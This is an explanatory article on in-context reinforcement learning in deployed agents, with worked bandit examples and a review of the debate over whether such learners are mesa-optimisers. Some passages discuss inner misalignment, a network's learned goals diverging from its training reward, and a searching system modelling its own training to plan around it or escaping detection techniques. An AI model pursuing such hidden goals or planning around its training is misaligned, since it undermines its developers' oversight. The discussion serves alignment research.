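# In-context reinforcement learning and test-time adaptation in deployed agents

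## How an agent with fixed weights can learn while it is in use

In-context reinforcement learning is improvement at a task through trial, error and reward while the weights of the agent's neural network, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Developers usually leave the weights unchanged once an agent is in use. The agent may still do better at its tenth attempt at a task than at its first, because its network receives a record of the first nine as part of its input. The research goes back to two 2016 papers, in which small networks learned to play simulated slot machines, and it has gained practical importance with language-model agents that keep notes on their own experience. Researchers agree that the weights stay fixed while the input changes, but they dispute whether the process is learned optimisation or only conditioning on observations.

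Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, then observes the result and chooses again. Its policy, usually written π, assigns a probability to each possible action. An episode is one complete run at a task. The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over an episode, often with later rewards discounted.

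In ordinary reinforcement learning, all the learning happens in the weights. A training algorithm collects episodes, estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the total reward, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats. This takes a great deal of experience. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RL²* that the best game-playing agents of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes for each Atari game, close to 40 days of unbroken play, whereas a human player had needed about two hours. They attributed the difference mostly to prior knowledge, because a person trying a new game already has a good idea of what games are like, while the network starts with no such knowledge.

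### Why an unknown task calls for memory

The standard setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A policy can therefore choose actions from the current state alone, ignoring how the agent got there, as long as the agent always faces the same task.

A policy that maps only the current view to an action is not enough when the task varies and nobody tells the agent which task it has. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Every kitchen keeps its pots and spices in different places, many of them out of sight, so the robot can't tell from the door which cupboard to open. After it opens one and finds only spices, the sensible next action changes, but the view from the door stays the same. The policy can't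 handle this because it would have to choose different actions for the same view.

This difficulty is a case of partial observability, in which the agent cannot see something that matters for its choice. Beck and colleagues treat the identity of the task as the hidden part, so each observation consists of the visible state, the agent's last action, and the reward that followed. The agent needs the reward as an input because it does not know in advance what the task rewards. A standard result for such problems is that the best policy depends either on the whole history of observations or on a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps everything in the history that is relevant to the choice.

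So the policy takes a second argument. In place of π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o, it becomes

π(a | o, C), with the weights fixed,

where C is the context: everything the agent can condition on at that step, such as past observations, actions and rewards, instructions and retrieved notes. The function π is the same at the first step and at the thousandth. C grows, and the agent's behaviour changes with it.

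Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define in-context reinforcement learning by how the agent adapts. The agent's weights must stay fixed during use, and its context must carry evidence about the task that improves later choices. The context may hold raw trajectories, demonstrations, summaries or written feedback. An agent that merely follows a prompt does not qualify. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, credit Laskin and colleagues with coining the term in 2023. They call its observable sign *in-context improvement*, meaning that performance rises as task-related information accumulates in the context.

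### Two arms and ten pulls

A simple bandit problem illustrates the formula. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several levers, or "arms", each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. This example has two arms, A and B. One pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.2; otherwise they pay nothing. A fair coin flip decides beforehand which arm is the better one, and the agent has ten pulls.

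A policy that ignores its history cannot do better than chance. Whichever arm it pulls, that arm is the good one half of the time, so the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 per pull, or 5.0 over ten pulls. An agent that knew the good arm from the start would expect 8.0.

A learning policy lies between the two. Suppose that the agent pulls A and wins. By Bayes' rule the probability that A is the good arm rises from 0.5 to

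(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now suppose that the agent had pulled B and lost. B loses with probability 0.8 if A is the good arm and 0.2 if B is, so the probability that A is the good arm is again 0.8. A loss on B is therefore as strong evidence for A as a win on A, and the same holds with the arms swapped. The order of the results does not matter either, so the agent can replace the history with a single counter that goes up by one for every result that favours A and down by one for every result that favours B. When the counter is at d, the odds that A is the good arm are 4 to the power d, which gives a probability of 0.8 at +1, about 0.94 at +2 and about 0.985 at +3.

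The best policy pulls A when the counter is positive, pulls B when it is negative, and chooses at random when it is zero. Both arms are equally informative, because whichever one the agent pulls, the result favours the truly good arm with probability 0.8. The agent can therefore always pull the arm that looks better, whereas in most bandit problems it may have to give up some reward now to learn about an arm it has neglected.

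The value of the policy follows pull by pull:

- First pull: the counter is at zero and the agent guesses. Expected reward 0.5.
- Second pull: the single result so far points to the good arm with probability 0.8. Expected reward 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.
- Third pull: both results point to the good arm with probability 0.64, and they cancel out with probability 0.32, in which case the coin is right half of the time. The agent is on the good arm with probability 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, so the expected reward is 0.68 again. A second result can only confirm the first or cancel it, and on average that brings no gain.
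- Fourth pull: at least two of three results point to the good arm with probability 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. Expected reward about 0.74.

The remaining pulls go the same way.

| Pull | Chance of being on the good arm | Expected reward per pull | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 1.86 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.896 | 0.738 | 3.34 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.942 | 0.765 | 4.87 |
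| 8 and 9 | 0.967 | 0.780 | 6.43 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.788 | 7.21 |

The best learning policy thus has an expected total reward of about 7.2. An agent that remembers only its latest result does worse. If it stays after a win and switches after a loss, it is on the good arm with probability 0.8 from the second pull onwards, and its expected total reward is 0.5 + 9 × 0.68 = 6.62.

The counter is the sufficient statistic for this problem. Before the last pull, it is always a whole number between −9 and +9, and the agent applies the same rule to it throughout. An observer who sees only the pulls would still report that the agent hesitates at first, then finds the better arm and settles on it.

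### Training a network to find the rule

A person can work out the rule for two arms on paper, but nobody can do this for richer families of tasks, so the 2016 papers proposed using reinforcement learning to find it. This approach, called *meta-reinforcement learning* or meta-RL, trains an agent by reinforcement learning on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. A slower outer loop sets the network's weights by training over thousands of tasks, and a faster inner loop adapts the agent to a single task. Some forms of meta-RL let the inner loop adjust weights too, but in the two 2016 papers the weights stay fixed and the adaptation happens entirely in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes as it processes its input.

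Duan and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. During training, the experimenters draw a task at random from a family of tasks, and the agent plays a fixed number of episodes of it. At every step the network receives the current state, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks whether an episode has just ended. It uses these and its internal state to compute a new internal state and a probability for each action. The internal state carries over between episodes of the same task, and the experimenters reset it when they draw a new task.

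The outer loop rewards the total over all episodes of a task, so exploring in the first episode can be worthwhile even if it lowers the reward there, because the network can use what it learns in later episodes. The best strategy differs from task to task, so no fixed behavior scores well across the family. The training algorithm can therefore raise the total only by finding weights that make the network use what it has seen. Duan and colleagues called the result a "fast" learning algorithm that a "slow" one has encoded in the weights, hence the name RL².

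Their first test used bandits in which each arm's probability of reward was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared the trained network with methods that statisticians had designed for such problems. Thompson sampling draws a guess at each arm's reward probability from the current posterior and pulls the arm with the highest guess. UCB1 adds a bonus to arms the agent has rarely tried. The Gittins index, which they had to approximate, is Bayes-optimal for an endless run of discounted pulls, meaning it gives the highest expected reward under the prior. The figures are total rewards, averaged over 1,000 problems.

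| Problem | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 arms, 500 pulls | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

On short problems the network matched or slightly beat the hand-made methods, partly because most of those methods are designed for good long-run results and miss some reward when there are only ten pulls. On the problem with the most pulls and arms, the network did clearly worse. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate recorded runs of the Gittins method, and it reached the Gittins level. This showed that the architecture could represent a better rule than reinforcement learning had found, so the limitation was in the outer loop.

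A second test used mazes, which the agent saw only as images. The agent had two episodes in each maze, with the target in the same place both times. On new small mazes, successful runs averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The weights stayed the same, but by the second episode the agent's internal state held some information about the target's location. This memory was not always reliable, and in some runs the agent found the target in the first episode but had to search for it again in the second.

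Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind (2016) reached the same design independently in the same month. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, they gave a recurrent network its last action, the last reward and the current step number. Each task was a bandit of 100 pulls, and they reset the network's internal state before each one. After training on 20,000 bandits, they set the learning rate to zero to fix the weights and tested the network on 300 new ones.

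On two-armed bandits with independent payout probabilities, the frozen network lost less reward than Thompson sampling or UCB but more than the Gittins method. Wang and colleagues picked the five best of 100 training configurations using half of the test runs and reported their results on the other half, so these results show what the method can achieve more than how a typical training run performs.

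Wang and colleagues then removed one input, the reward, and performance dropped to chance on every bandit task, including the easiest. This rules out the least impressive explanation of the results, that the outer loop had only trained in a good habit. The improvement within a task depends on the network receiving that task's rewards, just as the counter in the worked example cannot change unless the agent sees whether the arm gave a reward.

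The design of the training family matters as much. In a further experiment, the two arms mirrored each other: if one gave a reward with probability p, the other did so with probability 1 − p. The pair 0.8 and 0.2 belongs to this family. Wang and colleagues used 0.9 and 0.1, 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.6 and 0.4, as well as a version with p drawn uniformly. On mirrored arms, a loss on one arm is evidence in favor of the other. UCB and Thompson sampling in their usual form don't use this evidence because they estimate each arm separately. Networks trained on mirrored arms did about as well on these problems as the Gittins method, and better than networks trained on independent arms. But they did worse on independent arms, where counting a loss on one arm as a win for the other is misleading. A network can't tell the two cases apart unless its training rewarded doing so.

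The most revealing bandit experiment had eleven arms and allowed only five pulls. Nine arms gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5, and the position of the good arm changed from task to task. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount encoded which arm was good. Pulling it first yields 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for any other arm, but allows four pulls at 5 afterwards, for an expected total of 20.55. Trying the ordinary arms one by one until the good one is found yields an expected 11.0. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then stayed on the good arm. The inner loop can therefore include deliberately giving up immediate reward for information, which the two-armed example never requires because its arms are equally informative.

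Wang and colleagues also found that the inner loop differed from the algorithm that produced it. In bandits whose probabilities drifted during the task, the network's choices were consistent with a higher learning rate when the drift was fast and a lower one when it was slow, although the outer loop had no mechanism for adjusting its learning rate to each task. In a picture-choice task modelled on a classic experiment with monkeys, the network was shown pictures it had never seen in training. It guessed on the first trial and chose the rewarded picture from the second trial on. Even with the best settings, only 43 percent of training runs reached that level.

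The recipe Wang and colleagues drew from these experiments is to train a network with memory by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, feeding its last action and reward back in as input. The recipe depends little on the network being recurrent. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (Melo, 2022) used a transformer instead, the architecture behind today's language models. A recurrent network compresses the past into an internal state of fixed size, while a transformer keeps the past steps available and computes at each step how much weight to give each of them. On the two-armed bandit, a recurrent network could carry the counter from pull to pull and a transformer could recount the results every time, and both would make the same pulls.

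### Where the experience accumulates

Test-time adaptation is the broader term for any change in an agent's behaviour that comes from experience during use. Where that experience is stored determines how long it lasts, what it affects and how one might remove it.

An agent's gains through activations and context, the channel described so far, are large in some settings and always temporary. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent on 749 software-engineering tasks. It solved 5.3 percent of them when it started with no record of earlier attempts and 76.4 percent when its context contained the record of its own attempts at the same task. This increase overstates how much the agent can learn about software in general, because the record can contain a successful repair of the same problem. The improvement comes from the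 context alone, so the agent returns to 5.3 percent when the record is removed.

External memory is text or data that an agent writes during use and retrieves in later episodes. It is stored in a file or database outside the network and affects the agent only when some of it is retrieved into the context. In the formula, the weights are still fixed and the memory can act only through C, but C now depends on earlier decisions about what to write down and what to look up. Run and Ding trace both the adaptation and a common source of failure to this process of writing and retrieval. Suppose that the agent choosing between two arms saves its counter at the end of the day. The saved counter helps if the arms are the same the next day. If they have been swapped, a counter of +3 sends the agent to the wrong arm on the first pull, with an expected reward of 0.2 instead of the 0.5 that a fresh start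 would give.

The remaining way for an agent to learn is to change its weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) defines *test-time training* as training on a learning problem constructed from the individual case at hand. Retraining a chatbot every hour on the latest news does not qualify, because at any given moment the chatbot is the same for every user and every problem. The technique began in image recognition. According to the history in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hansen and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in 2021 with agents that kept adjusting their weights after deployment. The researchers reported better performance under changed conditions and easier transfer from simulation to real robots.

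A well-known recent example is *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which applies test-time reinforcement learning to language models on mathematics problems without access to the correct answers. The model produces 64 answers to each problem. The method treats the most frequent answer as correct, giving a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then updates the weights, and the process repeats on the same problems. On AIME 2024, an American school competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 54.9, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1 to 27.7. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on others.

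The reward in this scheme comes from the model's agreement with itself, whereas a bandit agent's reward comes from the arm it pulls. When the most common answer is wrong, the update makes the model more likely to give it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents a false answer gaining votes from round to round, and proposes checking answers with external tools before they are counted. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways the vote can go wrong. The model may favour a wrong answer overall, or a limited sample may by chance produce a majority for an answer the model does not favour overall. Drawing more samples fixes only the second problem. In *TTRL*, the method did little for weak starting models on hard problems. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8 to 0 percent on AIME, though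 it improved on two easier problem sets.

Experience can also be moved from an agent's context into its weights. Gou and colleagues gave their model a record of past attempts, then trained a copy to make the same decisions without that record. The copy solved 51.4 percent of the software tasks, keeping roughly two thirds of the gain from the record. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes related systems that move experience into the weights during a periodic "sleep" phase, and counts 87 papers on weight updates during deployment.

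The channels pose different problems for the people responsible for an agent. If learning changes the weights, it produces a new model, which they can at least compare with the old one and test again. If the agent learns through context or external memory, the model in use has the same weights as the one that passed its tests, and any difference in behaviour comes entirely from what has happened since. The following sections deal mainly with context and external memory.

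## The case that this is learned optimisation

Training optimises a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to increase reward. On one view of in-context reinforcement learning, the trained network then carries out a similar optimisation itself, in its activations and context. A deployed agent would therefore contain a second optimiser that nobody wrote, and that optimiser might pursue something other than what the developers rewarded. Alignment researchers call this mismatch inner misalignment.

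### What counts as an optimiser

Most of the debate starts from a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A network that training has made into an optimiser is a *mesa-optimiser* (the paper uses "mesa" as Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta"), and the algorithm that trained it is the *base optimiser*. The base objective is the criterion used in training, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected total reward. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion the network itself uses to select among possibilities. It is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance during training, rather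 than one a programmer specified.

Whether a network meets the definition depends on how it works internally. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no optimisation algorithm, because its designer did the optimising. Most image classifiers are similar, since training has optimised them for accuracy but they don't generally search for anything themselves. So doing well at a task, or even getting better at it, is not enough for a network to meet the definition.

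In the two-armed bandit from the previous section, two networks can make the same pulls after every possible history even though only one is an optimiser under the definition. Suppose the counter stands at +1, so arm A is the good one with probability 0.8. One network might calculate the expected reward of each arm, 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B, and pull the arm with the higher value. This network is an optimiser because it does a small search, scoring two candidates explicitly and choosing the better one. Another network might only check whether the counter is above or below zero. It would also pull A, but it is not an optimiser under the definition because it does not compare scores.

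An inner-loop learner clearly fits part of the description of learned optimisation. An optimisation process produced it, and it adapts its behaviour towards higher reward. It also depends on the reward it observes, since Wang and colleagues found in 2016 that their network's performance fell to chance when they removed the reward input. Whether it searches and whether it represents an objective are still open questions.

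The best argument that a network that adapts in context is searching is that Hubinger and colleagues use "search" broadly. They count ordinary learning algorithms as optimisers because these search through possible weights. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training networks, holds one set of weights at a time and adjusts it in a direction that improves the score, rather than choosing from a list of candidate networks. If that counts as searching through weights, then a network that holds one strategy at a time in its activations and revises it in response to reward has a good claim to be searching through strategies. Hubinger and colleagues lean towards this view when they cite *RL²* as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms.

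The comparison with gradient descent is weaker on the objective. Gradient descent uses the objective to compute every update. The bandit counter goes up or down by one depending on which arm gave a reward, and nothing in that update needs to represent "more reward" as a goal. The preference for reward could lie entirely in the final rule for choosing an arm.

*RL²* is also an awkward example because its designers wanted a learning algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish *meta-optimisation*, in which the system's task is itself optimisation, from *mesa-optimisation*, in which optimisation arises because it helps with some other task. *RL²* trains only on reward, but the experimenters chose tasks in which an agent had to learn in order to get it. The case for learned optimisation would be stronger if an inner learner also appeared where nobody had tried to build one.

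### The prefrontal cortex as an example

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind extended their earlier work on bandits into a theory of the brain. Generalising from that work, they claimed that an inner learning algorithm arises whenever a system has a memory and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains it on a series of related tasks. None of these three conditions includes learning to learn as a goal.

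The prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and decisions, seems to meet all three. With parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus, it forms a recurrent network that receives perceptions and information about past actions and rewards. The chemical messenger dopamine carries a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Neuroscientists had long assumed that this signal drives learning by changing the strength of connections in the brain. The 2018 paper builds on this assumption, proposing that over many tasks these slow changes shape the prefrontal network until its activity runs a second, faster learning algorithm. Dopamine would then drive the outer loop, and prefrontal activity would be the inner loop.

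To test the idea, the researchers trained a recurrent network on tasks from animal experiments. In one of these, monkeys earned juice by looking at one of two pictures. The experimenters occasionally changed the probability that each picture would yield juice, so the monkeys had to keep revising their choice. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex showed neurons whose activity reflected the animal's recent choices and rewards, and the expected value of each option. The trained network performed about as well as the monkeys, and the researchers found units in it that also appeared to track expected value from recent experience. The network still improved within a task with its weights fixed.

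This is better evidence than behaviour alone, because an optimiser would use a quantity like expected reward to score its options. But it isn't conclusive. In the two-armed bandit, the expected reward of arm A is a fixed function of the counter, so a unit that encodes the counter will track expected reward perfectly, even in the network that only checks the counter's sign. To tell whether a network is optimising or only checking the sign, a researcher would have to find out how the rest of the network uses that unit.

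A different experiment, the *two-step task*, comes closer to showing a search. An agent chooses between two options, say left and right. Each option usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other one, and the second stage may give a reward. Suppose the agent goes left, happens to land in the stage that right usually leads to, and gets a reward. A *model-free* learner strengthens whatever action came before the reward, so it goes left again. A *model-based* learner goes right, because it knows that right leads to the rewarded stage more often.

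The network behaved like the model-based learner, although the outer loop that trained it was model-free. The researchers took this as a sign that the network evaluates actions by looking ahead. A simpler explanation is that the network learned a fixed rule, "after a win by the rare route, switch", which it can follow without looking ahead. It can learn this rule if the usual routes stay the same throughout training.

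The work reached alignment researchers in 2020, when Adam Scholl wrote a post about the paper and about an interview with Matthew Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, who had worked on the research. Botvinick recalled that his group had started with one learning algorithm and saw another emerge that it had not set out to build. The post received more votes than any earlier post on the alignment researchers' forum. Some readers took the result as evidence that mesa-optimisation was likely and hard to avoid. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that the result was unsurprising because any good policy for such tasks has to depend on past observations.

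Hubinger took an intermediate position. He had described the two 2016 papers as the existing research that came closest to producing mesa-optimisers, but he agreed with Shah that the post was not new evidence for mesa-optimisation, because it gave no information about the networks' internal structure. His definition of mesa-optimisation depends on that structure, so a rising learning curve alone cannot show that a network meets it.

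### The argument from timing

Scholl's post left open why an outer loop that already learns would produce a second learner. Later in 2020, the alignment researcher Abram Demski suggested two reasons. Rewards from the environment may be too rare to learn from quickly, and an inner learner could help by giving itself faster feedback. Or the outer loop may adjust too slowly or too rigidly for the task. Demski thought speed was the more likely problem.

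A related reason is that the inner learner is more specialised. It only has to work for the family of tasks it was trained on, so it can assume that family's structure, whereas the outer loop has to work for almost any task. For example, OpenAI's Dactyl project trained a recurrent network to turn a cube in a robot hand, using many simulated hands with different physical properties. The network adapts to the hand it is controlling far faster than the training algorithm could retrain it. That skill would be useless in a video game, where the slower training algorithm would still work.

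Hubinger added that the outer loop changes the weights only after the agent has acted. If acting well within an episode requires learning from that episode, the network itself has to do that learning before the weights are updated.

In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik at first disagreed with his co-author. A training algorithm can also update the weights after every observation, and he suspected that a recurrent network trained this way on bandits would still learn to learn. If so, the delay could not be the basic explanation.

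Hubinger replied with a more general version. Let π* be the best policy for some task, and suppose that every reasonably fast algorithm that comes close to π* must perform some operation *f* on its current observations. A trained policy that does nearly as well as π* must then perform *f* too. The outer loop cannot perform *f* instead, however often it updates, because it can learn from an action only after the agent has taken it and received the reward.

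Mikulik accepted the logic but doubted that *f* could be learning. To him, learning suggests a lasting change. If a change lasts beyond the current step, an outer loop that updates at every step could already have made the same change in the weights by the time the next step begins. Within a single step, the policy only has to respond to what it observes. He wrote that such responsiveness can become very sophisticated without resembling a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

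Hubinger's counterexample was language modelling, where a model must infer from a prompt what the writer is trying to do and continue accordingly. Mikulik conceded that this is learning in the everyday sense, especially if a model could produce original proofs from new mathematical definitions. He still saw no reason it would require an inner reinforcement-learning algorithm.

For a deployed agent with fixed weights, part of this dispute doesn't apply, because no outer loop can make the lasting changes. Hubinger's argument is sound to that extent. The remaining question is how much *f* has to involve, and the two-armed bandit gives a rough measure. Nobody would call staying after a win and switching after a loss an optimiser, yet that rule achieves nearly three quarters of the best policy's gain over chance. A jump in performance after the first reward is therefore weak evidence of an inner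 learner. The shape of the curve is more informative. The simple rule stops improving at the second pull, while the counter keeps gaining to the end. An agent that reacts only to the latest result cannot produce that continued rise, so the rise is evidence that the agent accumulates information across pulls. It doesn't establish that the agent is searching, because adding one to a counter is enough to produce it.

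Mikulik's own explanation of why networks learn to accumulate evidence in their activations fits this example well. He argues that weights are poorly suited to tracking a single episode. A gradient step moves them a short way in a direction that suits the latest result, but the best policy for two arms has to switch from indifference to always pulling A after one win on A, and back to indifference after one loss. A network with memory can make that switch by changing one number. On this account, training produces an inner learner because activations are a convenient place to store a running summary, whether or not anything inside the network resembles reinforcement learning.

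### Four ingredients that most training already has

If the conditions for an inner learner were rare, developers could simply avoid them. Lee Sharkey argued that they are close to universal in Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post published by the AI safety company where he then worked. It lists four ingredients:

- observations that correlate with reward
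- observations that correlate with the agent's own past actions
- a memory that persists over time
- training on a distribution of tasks

An agent can learn to recognise when it is getting closer to something valuable if its observations correlate with reward. If its observations also reflect its past actions, it can judge whether those actions helped. Memory lets it refine that judgement and its idea of which task it is facing from step to step. Varied tasks make this adaptation useful, because an agent that always had the same task could just learn a fixed sequence of actions.

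Conjecture's post then argues that ordinary reinforcement learning supplies all four by default. In most games and robotics environments, the agent sees the states that produce reward and how its actions change the world. Bandits are an exception because the levers look the same whatever happened before, so the 2016 experiments had to include the last action and reward as inputs. Memory is standard wherever the agent can't see everything relevant, which includes most realistic settings. Even a network without internal memory can use its surroundings as memory by leaving things where it will see them later, although this is harder to learn.

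The argument about task distributions is the most ambitious. Even solving "a particular maze" can require a policy that works across a range of situations, because the agent may start from a random position or internal state, or may choose its actions partly at random and so reach the same junction by different routes. The post counts every such range as a distribution of tasks, though it calls this somewhat pedantic, and concludes that the line between an inner learner and an agent that merely adapts during a task is blurred.

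This step makes the conclusion too broad. Take an agent that starts at random points in a fixed maze and can always see where it is. It needs only a rule that assigns a move to each position. Its history is irrelevant, so training doesn't favour an inner learner, even though all the ingredients may be present. The same is true if the agent has a random internal state that it can safely ignore. As the robot cook in the unfamiliar kitchen showed, memory of past results is useful when something relevant is hidden and experience helps to reveal it. That situation is still very common, and probably normal for agents that work in the real world. The claim about "almost every" agent is therefore plausible for real-world agents but doubtful for agents trained on fully visible games.

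Conjecture's post locates the danger in agents that have learned to search or plan, rather than in inner reinforcement learners as such, and gives reasons to expect that larger inner learners will do so. In 2019, Guez and colleagues found that agents trained without any planning algorithm behaved as if they planned. Conjecture calls this weak evidence because it is only behavioural, and treats the comparison with the prefrontal cortex, a region heavily involved in human planning, as more speculative still. It is most convinced by the mathematical argument that the best policy under uncertainty has to weigh several possible worlds and choose an action in view of all of them. It still describes all these reasons as weak indications and leaves open what else planning would require.

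### Search and control

This concession depends on a distinction that Demski had already drawn in *Selection vs Control* between two things people call optimisation. *Selection*, which he also calls search, means evaluating a number of possibilities and keeping the best, as a chess program does when it compares lines of play. *Control* means acting on the world once at each moment, with no chance to take the action back, and correcting course along the way, as a thermostat or a guided missile does. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without comparing different sequences of heater settings.

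Optimisation is harder to assess in a controller than in a selection process. A selection process contains its own scoring rule, which an observer can use to compare its choice with a random one. *Selection vs Control* explains that with a controller, it is less clear what the unoptimised alternative would be. The controller may also not represent its goal internally, so an observer has to infer it, and more than one goal may fit. Demski still considers both concepts meaningful and objects to the way Hubinger and colleagues restrict the word "optimisation" to selection.

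The bandit network that only checks the sign of its counter is a controller in this sense. It moves towards the better arm and corrects itself when the evidence changes, without comparing scores. If control counts as optimisation, in-context reinforcement learning is learned optimisation almost by definition, but thermostats are then optimisers too, so the label gives little reason for concern. Under a definition that counts only search, the label would be a serious reason for concern, but the evidence from bandits does not support applying it.

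Demski first thought that search was more dangerous than control, because a system that searches over plans with a model of the world could include its own training process in that model and plan around it. The results on inner learners made him doubt that control is harmless. Unlike a thermostat, which has one fixed response to cold, a controller that learns can find new behaviour in situations its designers never considered. He also noted that a technique for detecting or preventing internal search could miss a learning controller. For instance, the technique might look for the heavy computation that search requires, and a learning controller may need very little.

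Whether training would favour search over simpler rules is a separate dispute. The usual argument for search is that training tends to favour compact solutions, and a short procedure that works out good actions can replace a long list of memorised ones. Even with two arms, an agent can face about 350,000 different histories of arms and results over ten pulls, while the counter needs only 19 values and one comparison. But the counter is a learning rule that does no search. A preference for compact solutions therefore makes it likely that a network will generalise across histories, without determining how it does so. Sceptics add that searching takes far more computation at each step than applying a good rule, so a training process that rewards efficiency should select against it.

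Even the people who introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" disagree about how strictly to read it. In an answer to Mikulik, Hubinger said he means something that mechanistically implements search. He would probably count humans, as untypical examples, but probably not a "bag of heuristics" unless the heuristics guide a planning process. Mikulik was willing to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but he wanted to keep the claim that, however one describes them, the goals inside a trained agent generally differ from the reward that shaped it. This claim can be true even if no network ever searches, but it doesn't support concluding that an agent is an optimiser from the fact that it learns in context.

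### Language-model agents

The theory was developed for small recurrent networks, and some participants in the 2020 discussion doubted that it applied to language models, because these carry no internal state from one word to the next. But a transformer can recompute what a recurrent network would have stored, as with the bandit counter, so the objection is weak when applied to learning from experience. Hubinger held that language modelling meets all the conditions for producing mesa-optimisers.

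One real difference between recurrent networks and transformers appears in a game where a player must think of a random number, announce a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble, and later reveal the number. A recurrent network can keep the number in its internal state. A transformer that has only the record of the game would have to unscramble its own announcement, unless the record also contains the random digits it used to make the number. A language-model agent is therefore less able than a recurrent one to make private commitments, and what it has learned during use must be recoverable from the text in its context, including its notes.

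Conjecture's four ingredients are unusually clear in agents trained by reinforcement learning on varied tasks. An agent that repairs software sees error messages and test results that correlate with reward. Its context contains its own commands and serves as its memory, and every repository has something the agent can discover only by trying. By this argument, such training should produce an inner learner.

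The search is also easier to find, because it may take place in writing. Today's reasoning models use a lot of computation to work through a problem before they answer, which weakens the claim that training will avoid search because it takes too much computation. An agent might write down three possible repairs, predict which one will pass the tests, and choose that one. That would be a search through a space of plans by an explicit criterion, and it would fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition if "internally" covers the agent's context as well as its network. But the criterion may come from the user's instructions, whereas the theory was about objectives that training had placed in the weights without anyone choosing them.

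An agent that writes out a search may still owe its improvement over repeated attempts to something else. Some of the gain that Gou and colleagues measured on software tasks, for instance, may come from copying a repair already in the record. Mikulik himself later pointed to research on *induction heads*, components of a transformer that look for an earlier passage resembling the current one and predict that what followed then will follow again. If that research is right, he wrote, a fairly simple mechanism, somewhat like looking up the most similar past cases, seems to drive all in-context learning. An agent that learned this way could improve a good deal by repeating what had worked in similar situations, without comparing plans.

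## The case that it is only conditioning on observations

Sceptics think none of this evidence requires a second optimiser. They expect training on tasks with hidden information to produce an agent that explores at first and later settles on what earns reward, because a sensible policy depends on what has happened so far. Researchers in the field often describe these agents in similar terms. Moeini and colleagues, for instance, write that some agents solve new tasks "by simply conditioning on additional context".

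### What theory predicts in advance

Rohin Shah argued for this view in the comments under Adam Scholl's 2020 post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. He reasoned that the best policy for a bandit with unknown arms must track past rewards and base its choices on them, and that researchers who apply reinforcement learning to a problem should expect a policy close to the best one. Anyone who accepts both premises could have predicted before the experiment that the trained network would explore and then exploit. In Shah's view, readers who became more worried about mesa-optimisation after seeing the result should already have expected it.

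Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a trained bandit network contains a search, which is odds of 3 to 7. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies those odds by the probability of the observation if the network searches, divided by its probability if the network doesn't. For the two bandit networks compared earlier, one that scores both arms and one that only checks a counter, this ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 0.3 however many pulls the researcher watches. It could change only if the researcher observed something that one network was more likely to produce than the other.

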